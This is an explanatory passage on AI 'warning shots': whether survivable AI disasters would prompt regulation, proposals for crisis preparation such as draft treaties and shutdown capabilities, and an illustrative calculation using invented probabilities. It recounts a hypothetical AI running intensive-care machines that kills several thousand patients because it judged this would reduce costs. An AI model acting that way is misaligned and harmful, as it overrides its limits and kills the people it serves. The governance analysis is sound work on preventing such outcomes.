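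By most of the LessWrong framework's tests, the Morris worm was a good warning shot. It was sudden, surprising and early, and everyone knew what had caused it. But the authorities punished one person and left the system largely unchanged. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that a policy window doesn't stay open indefinitely. So the best time to regulate AI could pass before the first large disaster, because hospitals, banks and armies may by then depend on AI too heavily to switch it off.

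### Preparing for a disaster nobody wants

Preparation can make people more likely to use a disaster well. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* describes a hypothetical AI that runs intensive care machines and kills several thousand patients because it has calculated that this would reduce costs and suffering. The news emerges one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another a faulty update, and relatives suspect murder. By the time investigators identify the AI as the cause, many people have settled on another explanation or lost interest.

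People would recognise a warning shot only if they already understood how an AI might cause such an event. A warning shot must also be unexpected, but it can meet both conditions if it surprises people who had dismissed the danger and matches what others had told them to look for.

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, go further. They think rivalry between the United States and China makes a binding agreement on advanced AI close to impossible today, and that rapid progress may have to wait for a crisis. They therefore recommend preparing for one:

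- Diplomats would draft treaties in advance, with agreed limits on unacceptable risks.
- Governments would give their AI safety institutes formal powers in a crisis, and define the conditions that trigger them.
- Engineers would develop ways to shut down or repair models quickly.
- Officials and experts in rival countries would set up private channels, like the Cold War hotline.
- Companies would share more information about their models' abilities and failures.

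*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets out draft terms for halting dangerous AI development while keeping current, safe uses available. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, by Gomez and Machado, examines which incidents should lead governments to coordinate internationally. They stress that a threshold works only if officials can get the data to show that an incident has crossed it. That could be difficult, because the companies with the best evidence of a failure would often lose the most by publishing it.

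*Preparing for a Warning Shot* points out that people make worse decisions when they are frightened or have something to lose. Preparation would also help with this problem, because governments and companies could commit in advance to what they would do if a particular event occurred. Dario Amodei of Anthropic once said that much stronger action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger" and on enough detail about the danger to write rules. A commitment would have to specify what counts as such evidence, or people could keep raising the standard after each incident.

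Preparing also carries a risk. Campaigners who are waiting for a warning shot may exaggerate ambiguous incidents, and people may then trust them less when a serious one happens.

### An illustrative calculation

The disagreement over whether there would be several chances to act can be put in numbers. The figures below are invented. Suppose that, after each survivable AI disaster, six things must go right for governments to stop the dangerous systems:

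1. The disaster makes a strong impression.
2. People blame AI for it.
3. They want less AI development, not more.
4. A workable policy is ready.
5. Governments adopt it.
6. The rules cover the right systems and last.

If each of the six steps has an 80% chance of going right, given that the earlier ones have, a single disaster leads to success about 26% of the time (0.8⁶ = 0.262). With three independent disasters, the chance that at least one leads to success is about 60% (1 − (1 − 0.262)³).

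The disasters would not be fully independent, though. If no workable policy existed after the first, there might still be none after the second. Suppose steps 4 and 5 depend on lasting political conditions, so that they hold either for all the disasters or for none. There is a 64% chance that they hold (0.8²). The other four steps succeed together 41% of the time in each disaster (0.8⁴), so at least one of three disasters gets through them 79% of the time. Multiplying 0.64 by 0.79 gives about 51%. The result falls further if more of the steps depend on lasting conditions, or if fewer disasters happen in time:

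| Survivable disasters in time | All steps independent | Two steps shared | Four steps shared | All six shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 60% | 51% | 39% | 26% |
| Two | 46% | 42% | 36% | 26% |
| One | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |

If dangerous systems arrive before any such disaster, this route has no chance of success. A disaster could also come too late to help. The median wait for a new law in the historical cases was 16 months, so a disaster a year before the point of no return would help only if officials could already issue emergency orders.

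Preparation most clearly improves the odds when the lack of a ready policy would waste every opportunity to act. With three disasters and two steps shared by all of them, raising the probability that a policy is ready from 80% to 95% increases the overall chance from 51% to 60%.

The calculation also assumes that people react the same way each time. If people got used to disasters, and the chance of each step fell from 80% in the first disaster to 70% in the second and 60% in the third, the chance that at least one of three otherwise independent disasters would prompt action would be only 38%. If people instead learned from each disaster, and the chance of each step rose from 80% to 85% and then 90%, the overall chance would be 78%.
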